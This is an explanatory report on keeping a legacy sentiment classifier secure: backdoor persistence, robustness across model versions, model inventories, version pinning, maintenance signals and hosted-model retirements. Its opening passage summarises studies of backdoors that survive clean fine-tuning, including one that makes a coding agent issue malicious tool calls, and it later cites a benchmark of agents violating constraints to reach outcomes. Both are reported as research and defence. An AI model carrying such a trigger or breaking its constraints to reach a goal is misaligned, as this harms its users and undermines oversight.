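These experiments used small models and mostly a simple classification task, but similar results have appeared in robotics. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers identified the parts of the network that barely change during fine-tuning and planted the backdoor only there. After clean fine-tuning, it still worked in 95.3% and 91.7% of cases in two simulated environments and in 79.8% of cases on real robots. An earlier method that did not target the stable parts worked in between 31.7% and 39.4% of cases. The backdoored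 model completed 95.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 96.4% for standard models, so a user would have had little reason to suspect it.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* extends the question to software-engineering agents, language models that edit code and run tools over many steps. The backdoor is meant to make the agent issue a malicious tool call. The user trains the agent first on harmless examples and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for completing tasks. The paper's method strengthens an existing backdoor through a small adapter and leaves the trigger unchanged, so an attacker would not need an unusual-looking trigger that a defender might search for.

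Further training is therefore an unreliable way to clean a suspect model. It may well remove a crude backdoor, but the company would not know which kind of backdoor the model had. Without knowing the trigger, the company also could not test whether the training had worked.

### Flaws that fine-tuning removes or creates

Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. In both Electra pairs, the fine-tuned model was harder to fool than the original. Qin and colleagues suggest this is because Electra's original training teaches it to spot substituted words, a task that resembles the attacks. With only two pairs, this explanation is little more than a guess.

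Training aimed at a specific weakness has a clearer effect, though it can make the model worse at other tasks. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, fine-tuned a Qwen2 model with seven billion weights on about 20,000 safety examples. Before the training, it rejected 14% to 17% of prompts from three automated methods for getting around safeguards. Afterwards, it rejected 44% of the prompts from one method and 86% and 91% from the other two. But its score on SST-2 fell from 0.84 to 0.52, about what guessing would achieve on a task with two possible answers.

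Specialised training can add a flaw to a model while making it more accurate, as happened with Foundation-Sec. It classified 74 matched pairs of scripts with 100% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for Llama. Fetterman then took malicious scripts that Foundation-Sec had classified correctly and rewrote them without changing what they did. Foundation-Sec missed 19 of the 153 rewritten scripts, and Llama missed none. Foundation-Sec's training had apparently made it depend on how certain commands are usually written. Tests using only scripts like those in its training data would have shown an improvement.

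The misses came from a few kinds of rewriting. Fetterman tested most of these on only four scripts each, so the results do not measure how often a real attacker would succeed. When Fetterman told the model to judge a script's overall purpose, it stopped missing one kind of rewrite, but its misses in another group of 43 scripts rose from 5 to 12.

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, report that fine-tuning on data from a particular field can make a model more vulnerable to attack even if nobody has tampered with the data, depending on the characteristics of the dataset. A fine-tuned model therefore needs its own security tests, because tests of the original model can't establish which weaknesses the fine-tuned model has.

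### Whether a newer version is more robust

Liu and colleagues tested successive GPT, Llama and Qwen models and found that newer versions in the same family were not consistently harder to attack. Of three versions of GPT-3.5, the middle one resisted misuse best but did worst on classification. It scored 0.19 on unaltered SST-2 sentences, compared with 0.87 for the version before it and 0.74 for the one after. It often failed to follow the required answer format, so its low score does not purely reflect poor robustness.

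The study also measured how much of its score a model loses under attack:

performance drop = (score on clean inputs − score on altered inputs) / score on clean inputs

Altering the task instructions cut the middle version's score from 0.19 to 0.04, or about 80%, and its successor's from 0.74 to 0.43, or about 42%. The percentage drop can make a poor model look better than it is, since a fall from 0.10 to 0.09 is only 10%, so it makes sense to look at the scores before and after the change as well. Among the Qwen models with 32 billion weights, the drop was larger after an upgrade in 11 of 15 comparisons.

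More recent models show the same unevenness in other kinds of test. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared models released in 2025 with their successors in nine product families, using 40 scenarios that tested whether an AI agent would break constraints to achieve a result. Five successors did better than their predecessors and four did worse. The clearest increases in violation rates were in the Grok and GPT families, at 22.8 and 14.9 percentage points.

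The evidence is more favourable for the security of the code that models write, which is separate from how well they resist attack. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven families, including releases from July and August 2026. Each model wrote 100 solutions to each of 119 programming tasks, or 380,800 programs in total. In every family, the newest release produced more code that both worked and passed the security tests than the oldest. However, the newest proprietary models were worse than their predecessors at avoiding some memory and integer errors. The researchers recommend repeating security checks after every change of model, because a better overall score can hide such a decline.

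Image models also vary in how easily they can be fooled. YOLO is a long-running family of models that locate objects in pictures. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) found YOLOv8 slightly harder to fool than YOLOv7 when recognising traffic lights, and credited YOLOv8's improved training. But in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), a T-shirt pattern designed to fool detectors worked every time against both YOLO11s and the newer YOLO26s, although each located at least 95% of the targets without the pattern. Failure rates for object detectors ranged from 18.2% to 78.3% across all the study's tests, and the study concluded that robustness depends mostly on the individual model.

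To compare its classifier fairly with a possible replacement, the company should attack each model separately with the same methods and effort, starting from the same ordinary messages. Using only altered messages created by attacking the old model would bias the comparison. The 400 messages in the invented example defeat the old classifier by definition, so almost any replacement would look better on them.

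## Listing the models in use and recording their exact versions

Before the company can test or replace its classifier, it has to find every place the classifier runs and identify the files each copy loads. It probably has no list to start from. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 popular open-source projects whose main functions depend on pre-trained models. In 58.9% of them, the models' names appeared only in the source code. Just 21.2% named all their models in documentation or configuration files, and among projects with more than one model the share was 13.5%.

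### Finding the models

Searching the source code for loading calls works better than searching for model names, because a program can ask for a sentiment classifier without naming one, as the company's may do. The best-known calls are from_pretrained in Transformers and torch.hub.load in PyTorch. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) compiled 355 loading patterns from 26 Python libraries in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*. Of the 383 matching files they checked, 73 (19%) were false alarms, where the match was, for example, a comment, demonstration code or a function with the same name from an unrelated package.

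Finding the code that loads a model may not reveal which model it loads, because the name can come from a variable, a configuration file or a command typed at startup. Yasmin and colleagues traced each loading call back through up to six levels of calling functions. In a pilot with 120 projects, more than 95% of the model-related activity lay within three or four levels. They still had to find the relevant files by hand in 15 projects. In 37% of the 401 projects studied, the program could swap one model for another, for example to save memory. The inventory has to include all the alternatives, since a single test run loads only one.

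Source code also doesn't show what is on a machine. Someone may have copied a model into a server image years ago and deleted the script that did it. The company therefore has to look in several other places:

- **Configuration:** deployment files, environment variables and startup commands can all name a model or a folder that contains one.
- **Container images:** weights files are usually large and have endings such as .bin, .pt, .ckpt, .safetensors, .onnx or .gguf, so a search by size and ending finds most of them.
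- **Caches:** each user account on each server may have its own. A model in a cache may be out of use, but programs on that machine can still load it.
- **Hosted services:** providers' network addresses and client libraries appear in the code. Invoices and logs of outgoing traffic help to find calls that the code search missed.

A company can't examine the files of a hosted model, but its inventory can record the provider, the exact model name in the request and any announced shutdown date. The name may not identify the exact version, because a provider can replace the model behind it, as Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. They cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. The company can watch for such changes by sending the same test messages at regular intervals and keeping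 the answers.

### From a name to a revision

The company needs to identify which commit of each downloaded model it is running. Recent versions of Hugging Face's download software keep each revision in a cache folder named after its full commit hash, so the commit is easy to find. The 2021 copy of the classifier predates this folder layout, so the company has to work out its commit from the files.

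The company can identify its version with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single byte of the file gives a different string. The company hashes its own files and compares the results with the versions in the repository's history. The weights alone can't identify the commit, because the classifier's PyTorch weights have never changed and so their hash matches commits from several years. The configuration and tokenizer files may narrow the range. If two commits differ only in the model card, the company's files match both, and the running model is the same in either case.

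The inventory should list a hash for every file the loader reads, including any chat template and Python code. In CVE-2026-4372 the attack was in the configuration file, so hashing only the weights would have missed it. If a file's hash matches the hash of the hub's copy, the two files are identical, but the match doesn't show who made the file. The company also needs to sign the inventory entry to be able to detect later changes to it. If no hash matches, someone may have converted or altered the copy. The company should then record its origin as unknown and keep the hash as the only exact identifier.

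The loader needs an entry too, with the versions of Transformers, PyTorch and any optional packages, because flaws in those libraries affect only certain combinations. These few versions still leave out most of the software. Cesarano and Monperrus counted 11,508 packages behind 48 open-source projects used in AI systems. Package managers can save the complete set of installed versions in a lock file, so the entry can point to that file instead of relying on a list kept by hand.

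Some models also depend on each other in ways that no tool checks. An adapter needs the base model it was trained on, and a search index needs the embedding model that produced its contents. If someone changes only one of the two, the system may keep running but give worse answers, so the entry for each should name the other.

The following entry covers the 2021 classifier. The details about the company are invented, and a real entry would give the hashes in full.

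| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name requested | distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english |
| Used for | Sorting customer messages, in production on two servers |
| Source | Hugging Face, downloaded in May 2021 |
| Revision | No record from 2021; full commit hash worked out from the files |
| Files | Weights, configuration and tokenizer files, each with its SHA-256 hash |
| Format | Pickle, 268 MB; the hub has had a safetensors copy since 2022 |
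| Bundled code | None |
| Loader | Transformers 4.5.1 and PyTorch 1.8.1, without the kernels package; lock file attached |
| Declared parent | DistilBERT base uncased |
| Connected parts | Rule that sends negative messages to the complaints team |
| Owner | Lead developer for customer support, with a named deputy |
| Last review | 1 October 2026 |
| Next review | 30 December 2026 |
| Open actions | Upgrade both libraries; switch to safetensors; find out whether anyone maintains the model |

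The format and loader rows matter most when read together. They show that the server loads a pickle file with a version of PyTorch too old to have the weights_only setting. A list of models or a list of libraries alone would not show this.

### How the list grows

An inventory soon goes out of date, mostly because developers add models and rarely remove them. Banyongrakkul and colleagues followed 310 open-source repositories, starting with the first release in which each used a pre-trained model. They compared each release with the next, for a total of 2,814 transitions, and counted changes in models and libraries.

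| | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions with at least one change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Individual changes | 1,426 | 14,413 |
| Share that were additions | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Share that were removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Share that were replacements | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Share that were version updates | Not measured | 38.9% |

The researchers grouped the releases into 451 lines of development. Developers removed a model in only 8.2% of these lines, compared with 35.5% for libraries. Of the 217 lines in which the models changed, 39.2% ended with more models than they began with and 10.6% ended with fewer. Where the number grew, it typically doubled.

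These figures count the places in the code where a program loads a model, so loading a model already in use from a new place counts as an addition. Stanza, a language-processing model, was the second most frequently added model, although it appeared in only two lines of development. The number of different models therefore grew more slowly than these figures. Each additional loading call still matters for the inventory because it needs its own version pin.

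The comparison with libraries is also uneven because the study counted library version updates as changes but could not detect the equivalent updates to models. It missed cases where a publisher replaced the weights under an existing name or a developer requested a newer revision. The true gap is probably smaller than the reported one between 14.4% and 38.1%, though this problem doesn't affect the removal figures.

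Security hardly appears among the reasons developers gave for changing models. They explained 328 of the 1,426 model changes in commit messages, release notes and similar places. New functions accounted for 36.6% of these and gaps in testing for 32.6%, as when developers added a small model to test a program. None of the study's five themes or 20 sub-themes for model changes concerns security. The closest are the retirement of a model or function (12 changes) and updates by the publisher of a model or library (11 changes). In a separate sample of library changes, "security and policy constraints" explained 3 of the 60 changes with a stated reason, too few to show that developers treat libraries differently.

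The study also can't show whether the accumulated models were unsafe, because the researchers did not look for flaws in them. No reason was documented for 77% of the model changes, and some of those may have been security fixes. All the repositories were active Python projects with regular releases, so the results may not hold for software that its developers have abandoned. There is much better evidence that old models accumulate, so the company can't count on ordinary development work to remove them.

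Many models exist only to test software, and the company can usually delete these without affecting customers. Until it does, they need inventory entries like any other model, because a build server that loads a malicious test model runs the model's code just as a production server would.

### What a pin protects and what it blocks

The company pins the classifier by putting the full commit hash in every call that loads it. Banyongrakkul and colleagues reproduce code from another project that loads the same classifier with two calls, one for the tokenizer and one for the weights, and neither call specifies a revision. A developer who pinned only the weights could later load them with a changed tokenizer.

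Projects usually omit the revision. Yasmin and colleagues found a model version in only 47 of their 401 projects (12%), always in the code rather than in documentation or configuration files. The share using strict pins is even lower, because the 12% includes version tags, which a repository's owner can move to another commit.

Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, classify a missing model version as a code smell, a coding practice that makes software worse without necessarily causing a failure. It is one of nine they describe for programs that use large language models. Their detection tool found at least one of the nine in 73.5% of 692 open-source projects. Since the other eight include practices such as leaving out a system message, we can't tell from this figure how many projects failed to specify a model version.

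Pinning a model to a specific commit prevents unannounced replacement. If the publisher changes the main branch, or a stranger takes over an abandoned name, the company's program will still request the old commit. But pinning also blocks improvements. If the company had pinned the classifier's 2021 revision, its servers would never have received the safetensors copy.

The available measurements of this drawback come from ordinary software packages, so they are evidence by analogy. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated 20,000 projects that use npm, the main package manager for JavaScript. One simulation kept the projects' own version rules, which often accept compatible updates automatically. The other pinned every package that a project requested directly and left the pins unchanged for about a year. With pins, projects averaged 2.70 packages with known vulnerabilities,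 compared with 2.13 under their own rules, and 8.78 outdated packages, compared with 5.96. At least half the projects had no package with a known vulnerability in either simulation, so a minority with many such packages accounts for the vulnerability averages.

That paper's title refers to protection against malicious updates, where pinning helped less than its supporters expect. An npm package often depends on many others, and pinning only the top-level packages still lets the rest change. In projects with more than 498 packages, the researchers' model predicts that pinning increases the number that can change, because npm then installs several versions of the same package.

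This second result doesn't apply well to the classifier, because a commit hash pins every file in the classifier's repository and the classifier needs no other repository. It is more relevant to a model that refers to something outside its own repository, such as an adapter with a separate base model or a configuration that refers to a kernel elsewhere on the hub. Pinning the adapter doesn't necessarily pin the base model, so the company has to pin both.

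Java projects pin their dependencies by default. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye, 2025) defines a pin as stale if a newer compatible version of the library was available when the project published its own release. More than 60% of the projects that used the 500 most popular libraries had stale pins. Developers were still working on these projects, since they had just published a release, but they left the old versions in place. According to the paper, 10% of the possible upgrades to a newer compatible version would have reduced the number of known vulnerabilities and 3% would have added some.

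Neither study shows how many fixes a model pin blocks. Model publishers seldom reissue corrected weights, so the number is probably lower than for package pins. But a stale model pin is harder to notice, because a newer commit in the model's repository may only correct the model card. A real successor often has a different name, and no package manager will report it.

How long a pin delays a fix therefore depends on how often someone reviews the model. If the company reviews the classifier every 90 days and a fix is equally likely to appear on any day, the fix waits 45 days on average and 90 at most, plus the time for testing. Without scheduled reviews, the wait has no limit, so a pin should have a review date and a named owner who will act on it.

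At the review, the owner compares the pinned commit with the newest one, reads what changed in each file and looks for a successor or a warning. The owner then either moves the pin after testing or keeps it, writes down why and sets the next review date. A serious security notice should lead to a review at once, because waiting for the next scheduled review in a 90-day cycle could leave a known flaw in place for two months or more. Vikram and colleagues recall the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit agency that left a known flaw in the Apache Struts library unrepaired for over two months after a patch was available. Attackers obtained the data of more than 140 million people.

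### Bills of materials

A company with many systems needs an inventory that software can search. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a system. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, started with ordinary software and now have extensions for AI. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) describes what each format can hold. SPDX can record an AI-related file's name, licence and checksum, and link a software component to a CVE. CycloneDX can list AI components and datasets with their hashes, show which components depend on which, and attach known vulnerabilities to them.

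Suppose researchers find a backdoor in the classifier. If the company has a bill of materials for every deployed system, it can find which systems contain the model by searching for the hash of the weights file. This finds exact copies, even renamed ones. It misses the safetensors copy, which holds the same weights in another format, and any quantised or fine-tuned versions, because these are different files with different hashes. The company therefore also has to search for the hash of every known format and for models with the classifier recorded as their parent.

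The search for parent models works only as well as the publishers' records. Qin and colleagues found no parent for many of the text classifiers they collected, and a tool that builds a bill of materials from model cards will have the same gaps. A model with no declared parent looks the same in the list as one trained from scratch. Merged models have several parents, and Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing frameworks for signed build records can't represent this.

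Even a complete entry may be wrong, since publishers write their own model cards and nobody has to check them. A hash in a bill of materials lets the company confirm that a file hasn't changed since someone wrote the bill. But according to Safronov and colleagues, neither format cryptographically links the weights to the data and code that supposedly produced them, so the company can't use the hash to verify the publisher's claims about training.

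A bill of materials may also fail to show which models depend on a flawed library. The company's might list Transformers 4.57.6, note that CVE-2026-4372 affects it, and list two models on the same server. Safronov and colleagues object that such a notice is attached to the library and has no link to the models that depend on it. The company would therefore not learn that only one of the models can move to version 5 immediately. The inventory's loader and bundled-code fields supply part of that link if someone fills them in.

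The proposed Trusted AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM) has separate records for training data, training code, weights, configuration and the code that runs the finished model. Whoever creates a record signs it and includes a hash of the item. Links between the records show which data and code produced which weights. The code records also refer to lists of known vulnerabilities, so someone could start from a CVE in a library, find the code that uses the library and then find the systems that run that code.

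TAIBOM's own designers made the comparison with SPDX and CycloneDX, arguing through four uses without measuring how well any of the formats works in practice. They also caution that "trusted" does not mean secure, and a correctly signed record can describe a model with a backdoor. For old models, the larger difficulty is that the records have to come from the people who did the work. The company could sign records for its copy of the classifier's weights, the configuration and the software that loads them, but only the people who trained the model could vouch for the training data and code.

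## Finding out whether a model is still maintained

The classifier's inventory entry doesn't show whether anyone still maintains the model. The hub shows when the repository was last changed and how many people downloaded it, but not whether anyone would fix a flaw. The best evidence is how the publisher responded to past reports of problems. Many models have no such record, so the company has to combine several weaker signs.

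### Why the last-commit date misleads

*Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Franch and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 380,000 models. At least half had three commits or fewer, and 71% had fewer than five. The median time between commits was 27 minutes, but the mean was 52.6 days.

The two averages probably differ so much because publishers upload a model in several quick commits and then leave it alone. For example, a publisher might upload the weights, configuration, tokenizer and model card in four commits, then correct a typo seven months later. If the gaps between commits are 20 minutes, 27 minutes, 27 minutes and 210 days, their median is 27 minutes and their mean is 52.5 days, almost exactly the study's figures. A visitor to the page just after the typo correction would see a recently updated model.

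Some commits are automated. A training script can save the weights to the hub after every step, which the researchers say gives "an illusion of high maintenance". One repository had 97,237 commits. Two bots, SFconvertbot and librarian-bot, were among the most frequent commit authors on the site. If an owner had to accept a bot's commit, it still shows that somebody was looking after the repository on that date.

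An old date can be just as misleading. *How Python Audio Libraries Change Across Releases* (2026), a study of code repositories, calls a repository dormant after twelve months without a commit. By that definition, the classifier's repository has been dormant since December 2024. The study also places librosa and SpeechBrain, two libraries still under steady development, in a category for repositories with less than a quarter of the commits they had in their busiest twelve months. A finished model needs even fewer changes than a library, so twelve months without a commit is a good reason to check whether a model is still maintained, but doesn't prove that it isn't.

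The kind of change matters more than its date. Castaño, Franch and colleagues used a version of DistilBERT, a neural network, to sort 2.76 million commits by their messages. It labelled 89.3% as improvements or routine updates and only 2.46% as purely corrections. The paper's examples of corrections are a typo and faulty sample code in a README file, so repairs to weights presumably make up much less than 2.46% of commits. The study can't show how much less, because a publisher who replaces flawed weights may describe the change only as "update pytorch_model.bin", which the network counted as an improvement.

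PyTorch weights were the most frequently edited file, but their share of edits fell as models aged. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises another study with a similar result, in which later changes were increasingly to documentation and configuration. A recent commit to an old model is therefore weak evidence that its weights have changed.

The 2023 study also divided the models into two groups, using the number and spacing of commits, the number of authors and the share of discussions that someone had closed:

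| Group average | High maintenance | Low maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of models | 16.4% | 83.5% |
| Commits | 28.7 | 3.0 |
| Longest period without a commit | 171 days | 256 days |
| Discussions closed | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The 16.4% of models in the busier group don't necessarily have publishers who fix flaws. The researchers set the method to find two groups, so one would have been busier however little maintenance there was. Automatic commits can put a neglected model in that group, and a finished model with an attentive publisher may land in the other. The long gaps between commits are more useful. Even in the busier group, the longest gap averaged almost six months.

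A later study, *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024), covered more than 200,000 commits and 1,200 releases from over 50,000 models. A release is a tag, such as v1.0, that a publisher attaches to one commit. There was roughly one release for every 40 models, so the lack of a new tag is weak evidence that a model is unmaintained. A new tag doesn't prove that the weights changed either, since the study found that releases tended to combine significant changes, particularly to documentation.

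### Signs worth checking

Nothing suggests that developers routinely check whether a model is maintained before they choose it. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 publishers and 95 users of language models. Of the users who rated the information they rely on, 40.3% called model size critical, 37.5% documentation and 13.9% download figures. The survey's list of ten items did not include maintenance. Users and publishers also disagreed about where publishers should record important information, and users compensated by checking several platforms, testing the model themselves and looking at what others said about it. Only about 5% of invited users took part, so the percentages are rough.

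The company can start with the discussions on the model's hub page and the issues in its code repository. It should look for reports of defects and check whether someone with permission to change the files answered them, and whether a change followed. Many unanswered reports are good evidence of neglect. If there are no reports, the company can't tell from the tracker whether the publisher would respond to one.

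How quickly a project resolves issues is of limited help in telling whether it is still maintained. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) examined 28 code repositories for tools that test how easily models are fooled. It classed five as active, 22 as inactive and one as archived. The median number of closed issues was 16 for the active repositories and zero for the inactive ones, but the time taken to resolve issues did not clearly separate the two groups. This may be because resolution time leaves out issues that nobody resolved. For example, a project that resolved two issues within a day in 2021 and none since would still have a short resolution time.

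Next, the company should check which files have changed. The hub's file list shows each file's latest commit separately from the repository's overall date. None of the classifier's later commits changed its PyTorch weights, so they aren't evidence that the model is still maintained.

A successor named in the new_version field shows which model the publisher now focuses on. If the field is empty, the publisher's other models may include a successor, but their names may not identify it. In a study of version naming, Ajibode and colleagues found two models from one owner, test_classifier and emotion_text_classifier, with the same base model and nearly identical configurations, but the names don't show whether one replaced the other. They also found that only 17% of the derived releases they studied named the method used, such as fine-tuning or quantisation, so a model with a newer name may be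 a compressed copy of the same weights. Even if there is a genuine successor, the publisher may still be fixing the old model, and the company would have to test the successor before switching.

Last, the company should look for a security contact, which may be on the model card, in a SECURITY.md file in the code repository or on the publisher's website. It should also check whether the security policy covers weights or only code. A contact doesn't guarantee a fix, as Hugging Face's response to the Diffusers checkpoint report showed.

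If the signs conflict, the company can ask the publisher whether it would fix, or at least announce, a security flaw in the model, and for how long. The classifier's publisher, Hugging Face, is easy to reach. The company should set a deadline for the answer, such as the review on 30 December. If no answer comes, it records the model as unmaintained, with the date and the evidence, and changes the entry if somebody replies later. This may be unfair to a publisher who was away, but wrongly treating the model as maintained would leave the company waiting for a fix that nobody is working on.

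### Fixes that reach GitHub but not the hub

Publishers often keep training code on GitHub, a site for developing software, and put only the finished model on the hub, so one can change without the other. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared the GitHub and Hugging Face histories of 325 model families, which included 904 models on Hugging Face. Changes on GitHub mostly concerned model versions, code quality, performance and dependencies, while those on Hugging Face mainly concerned descriptions, data handling and the setup for running the model.

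One example is the Indonesian language model cahya/bert-base-indonesian-522M. Its owner created the Hugging Face repository on 23 June 2020 and did not change it again until 22 September. In July and August, the GitHub repository received updates to the model card, corrected model names, a change of base model in the code and a new training script. Only a few of these updates appeared on Hugging Face when work there resumed, mainly configuration files and converted weights. Someone who relied on the Hugging Face page would have had outdated or incomplete information.

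The most common pattern, in 39.4% of the families, was limited overlap and long delays between the two sites, often with work continuing on one after it had stopped on the other. Across the study, changes on GitHub were followed by changes on the hub after 15.82 days on average. However, the researchers compared the timing of activity and did not trace individual changes, so a burst of GitHub fixes followed two weeks later by a new paragraph on the model card would look synchronised. The study shows that fixes can easily go missing, but it does not measure how many do.

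The company has reason to check both the model's hub page and its GitHub repository, since one may be active while the other is not. It can list the GitHub commits made since the weights on the hub last changed and read those that mention a bug, the tokenizer or retraining. A fix to the training code doesn't change the weights on the hub until somebody retrains the model and uploads the result. A fix to the code that prepares the model's input may be usable straight away, but only if the company copies it from GitHub.

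### Retirement schedules for hosted models

Providers of hosted models publish much clearer promises. OpenAI gives minimum notice periods, and so does Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Google lists its shutdown dates in *Gemini deprecations*, and Kim says its policy gives an "earliest" shutdown date for generally available models. The schedule also covers previews of Google's agents.

| Provider | Notice | Recent and scheduled retirements |
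|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5 and o3: 11 December 2026; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 14 January 2027; GPT-5.1: 1 April 2027 |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 30 November 2026; Claude Opus 4.5: 22 January 2027 |
| Google | An earliest possible date for generally available models; at least 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 3 Pro preview: 9 March 2026; Gemini 2.0 Flash: 1 June 2026; Antigravity preview agent: 5 October 2026 |

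These promises are not absolute. OpenAI gave only 92 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but its schedule lists no reason for this retirement. In a thread title on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that the shutdown comes "without required notice". Microsoft normally retires a generally available model 18 months after launch, but reserves the right to retire one in an emergency if it finds a security problem. A security flaw in a hosted model could therefore force the company to move to another model at very short notice.

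A model may stay available after its "earliest" retirement date. Anthropic listed Claude Haiku 4.5 for retirement no sooner than 15 October 2026, and the model was still active in early December. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026.

The dates also depend on where the company gets the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Consumer applications can follow a different timetable. OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from the application, but did not change developers' access at the time. The inventory should give the date from the platform the company uses.

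Longer notice seems to help customers move in time, though not reliably. Kim estimates that 89% of moves away from retired Anthropic models were late, meaning they came after the shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and only 13% of moves away from it were late, but customers may have planned ahead because they had to rewrite their programs to leave. For gpt-4-vision-preview, which had six months' notice, 97% of the matched changes were late. Across 13 retirements, longer notice was moderately linked to fewer late moves, but chance could plausibly explain the link.

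Missing a shutdown doesn't always produce a visible error. In about 8% of the genuine moves that Kim's coders checked, the program had hidden the failure. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. An emailed notice may not prevent this, because it goes to the account holder, who could be a contractor who left long ago. The company can instead have a program read the shutdown_date field that OpenAI provides for its models, and compare Anthropic's schedule with the usage export from Anthropic's console, which lists models by access key.

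Fine-tuned models need the most attention. OpenAI shuts them down together with their base models. Kim found that replacing a fine-tuned model took a median of 693 added lines of code, compared with six for an application that only sent prompts.

A provider may stop fixing a model before its retirement date, which is when the model stops answering requests. Anthropic labels models "legacy" when they still work but no longer receive updates, though none of its listed models had that status in early December. For a deprecated model, it is safer to assume that the provider will put its effort into the replacement.

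### Unannounced updates to hosted models

A provider can repair a hosted model for every customer at once, without anyone downloading anything, but it can also make the model worse in the same way. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users but that the provider doesn't publicly link to a named version and date. The change may be in the weights, a safety filter, the standing instructions the provider gives the model, or the rule that decides which model handles a request.

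One paper scored nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on what outsiders can find out about their models' versions and changes. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin to a fixed snapshot. Two published a list of which snapshot each general name currently pointed to. Eight kept a public record of changes, mostly new models and prices. Three or four recorded changes in the behaviour of existing versions (the paper gives both numbers), and two flagged changes that mattered for safety.

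A general name such as deepseek-chat is a poor inventory entry because the model behind it can change. DeepSeek kept that name for nineteen months while moving it through ten releases. It published these releases, but a program that requested deepseek-chat would have received each new model without any change to its own code. Groq, which runs other publishers' models, similarly redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. A company that rents an open model from a host therefore has less control over it than it would over its own copy.

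Pinning a snapshot reduces this problem but can't rule it out. An outsider couldn't confirm at any of the nine providers that the model answering a request was the one described in the published safety tests. The provider itself supplies the version name in the reply. Of the seven hosts in the study, Replicate came closest to a remedy. It identified each deployed version with a hash of its contents and kept old versions available, but customers still have to trust the hash that Replicate reports. Together AI was the only host to state the precision at which it ran each model, even though quantisation can change the answers.

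The study measured what providers disclose, so it doesn't show how often they make changes without announcing them. One person scored the providers using public documents and ordinary access, and a second checked the evidence but did not rescore them. The main finding, that there was no documented way to verify a served model, is still hard to dispute, because the researchers looked for one and a single example would have contradicted it.

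Before the company starts sending regular test messages to a hosted model, it should read the terms of service. Six of the nine providers had clauses that restricted benchmarking or could plausibly extend to it. Most of these clauses target competing products, so they would hardly apply to a company checking its own message sorter. Cohere's terms are broader and forbid using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes".

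### Support for open weights

Publishers of open weights have less reason to set an end date for support, since the model keeps working after they lose interest. The licence doesn't normally require them to maintain it either. The classifier's licence, Apache 2.0, provides the files "as is" and without warranties, so it doesn't oblige the publisher to fix flaws.

Any promise of continued support would have to be in the model card, the publisher's security policy or a paid support contract. The company should check that the promise covers the weights, not just the loader or the sample code, and that it specifies an end date and how users will hear about a fix. If the publisher offers nothing more specific than a general statement that it takes security seriously, the company should plan as if no fix will come.

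### What laws and standards require

Two EU laws bear on whether somebody has to keep a model secure or documented. The two main technical texts are voluntary.

| Text | Status | Dates | Main relevance to old models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers must handle flaws during a support period |
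| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding | Since 2 August 2025; by 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before that date | Providers must keep documentation up to date |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Follows a technical specification of April 2025 | Developers supply security updates where possible |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Voluntary | July 2024 | Developers look for flaws and respond to them |

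The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers that sell hardware or software in the EU. From December 2027, they must handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. They must provide a contact for reporting flaws, normally supply security updates for free, and tell buyers the month and year in which support ends. Products on the market before then are exempt from these duties unless someone substantially modifies them later. The reporting duties also cover older products, and a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours.

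It is debatable whether a model file counts as a product under the Act, which defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. A safetensors file contains numbers and no code, which is an argument for excluding it. But the numbers determine what the finished program does, so a regulator could reasonably treat them as one of its components. The question matters less for a complete application that includes the classifier, because the application is clearly software and its manufacturer must also handle flaws in its components.

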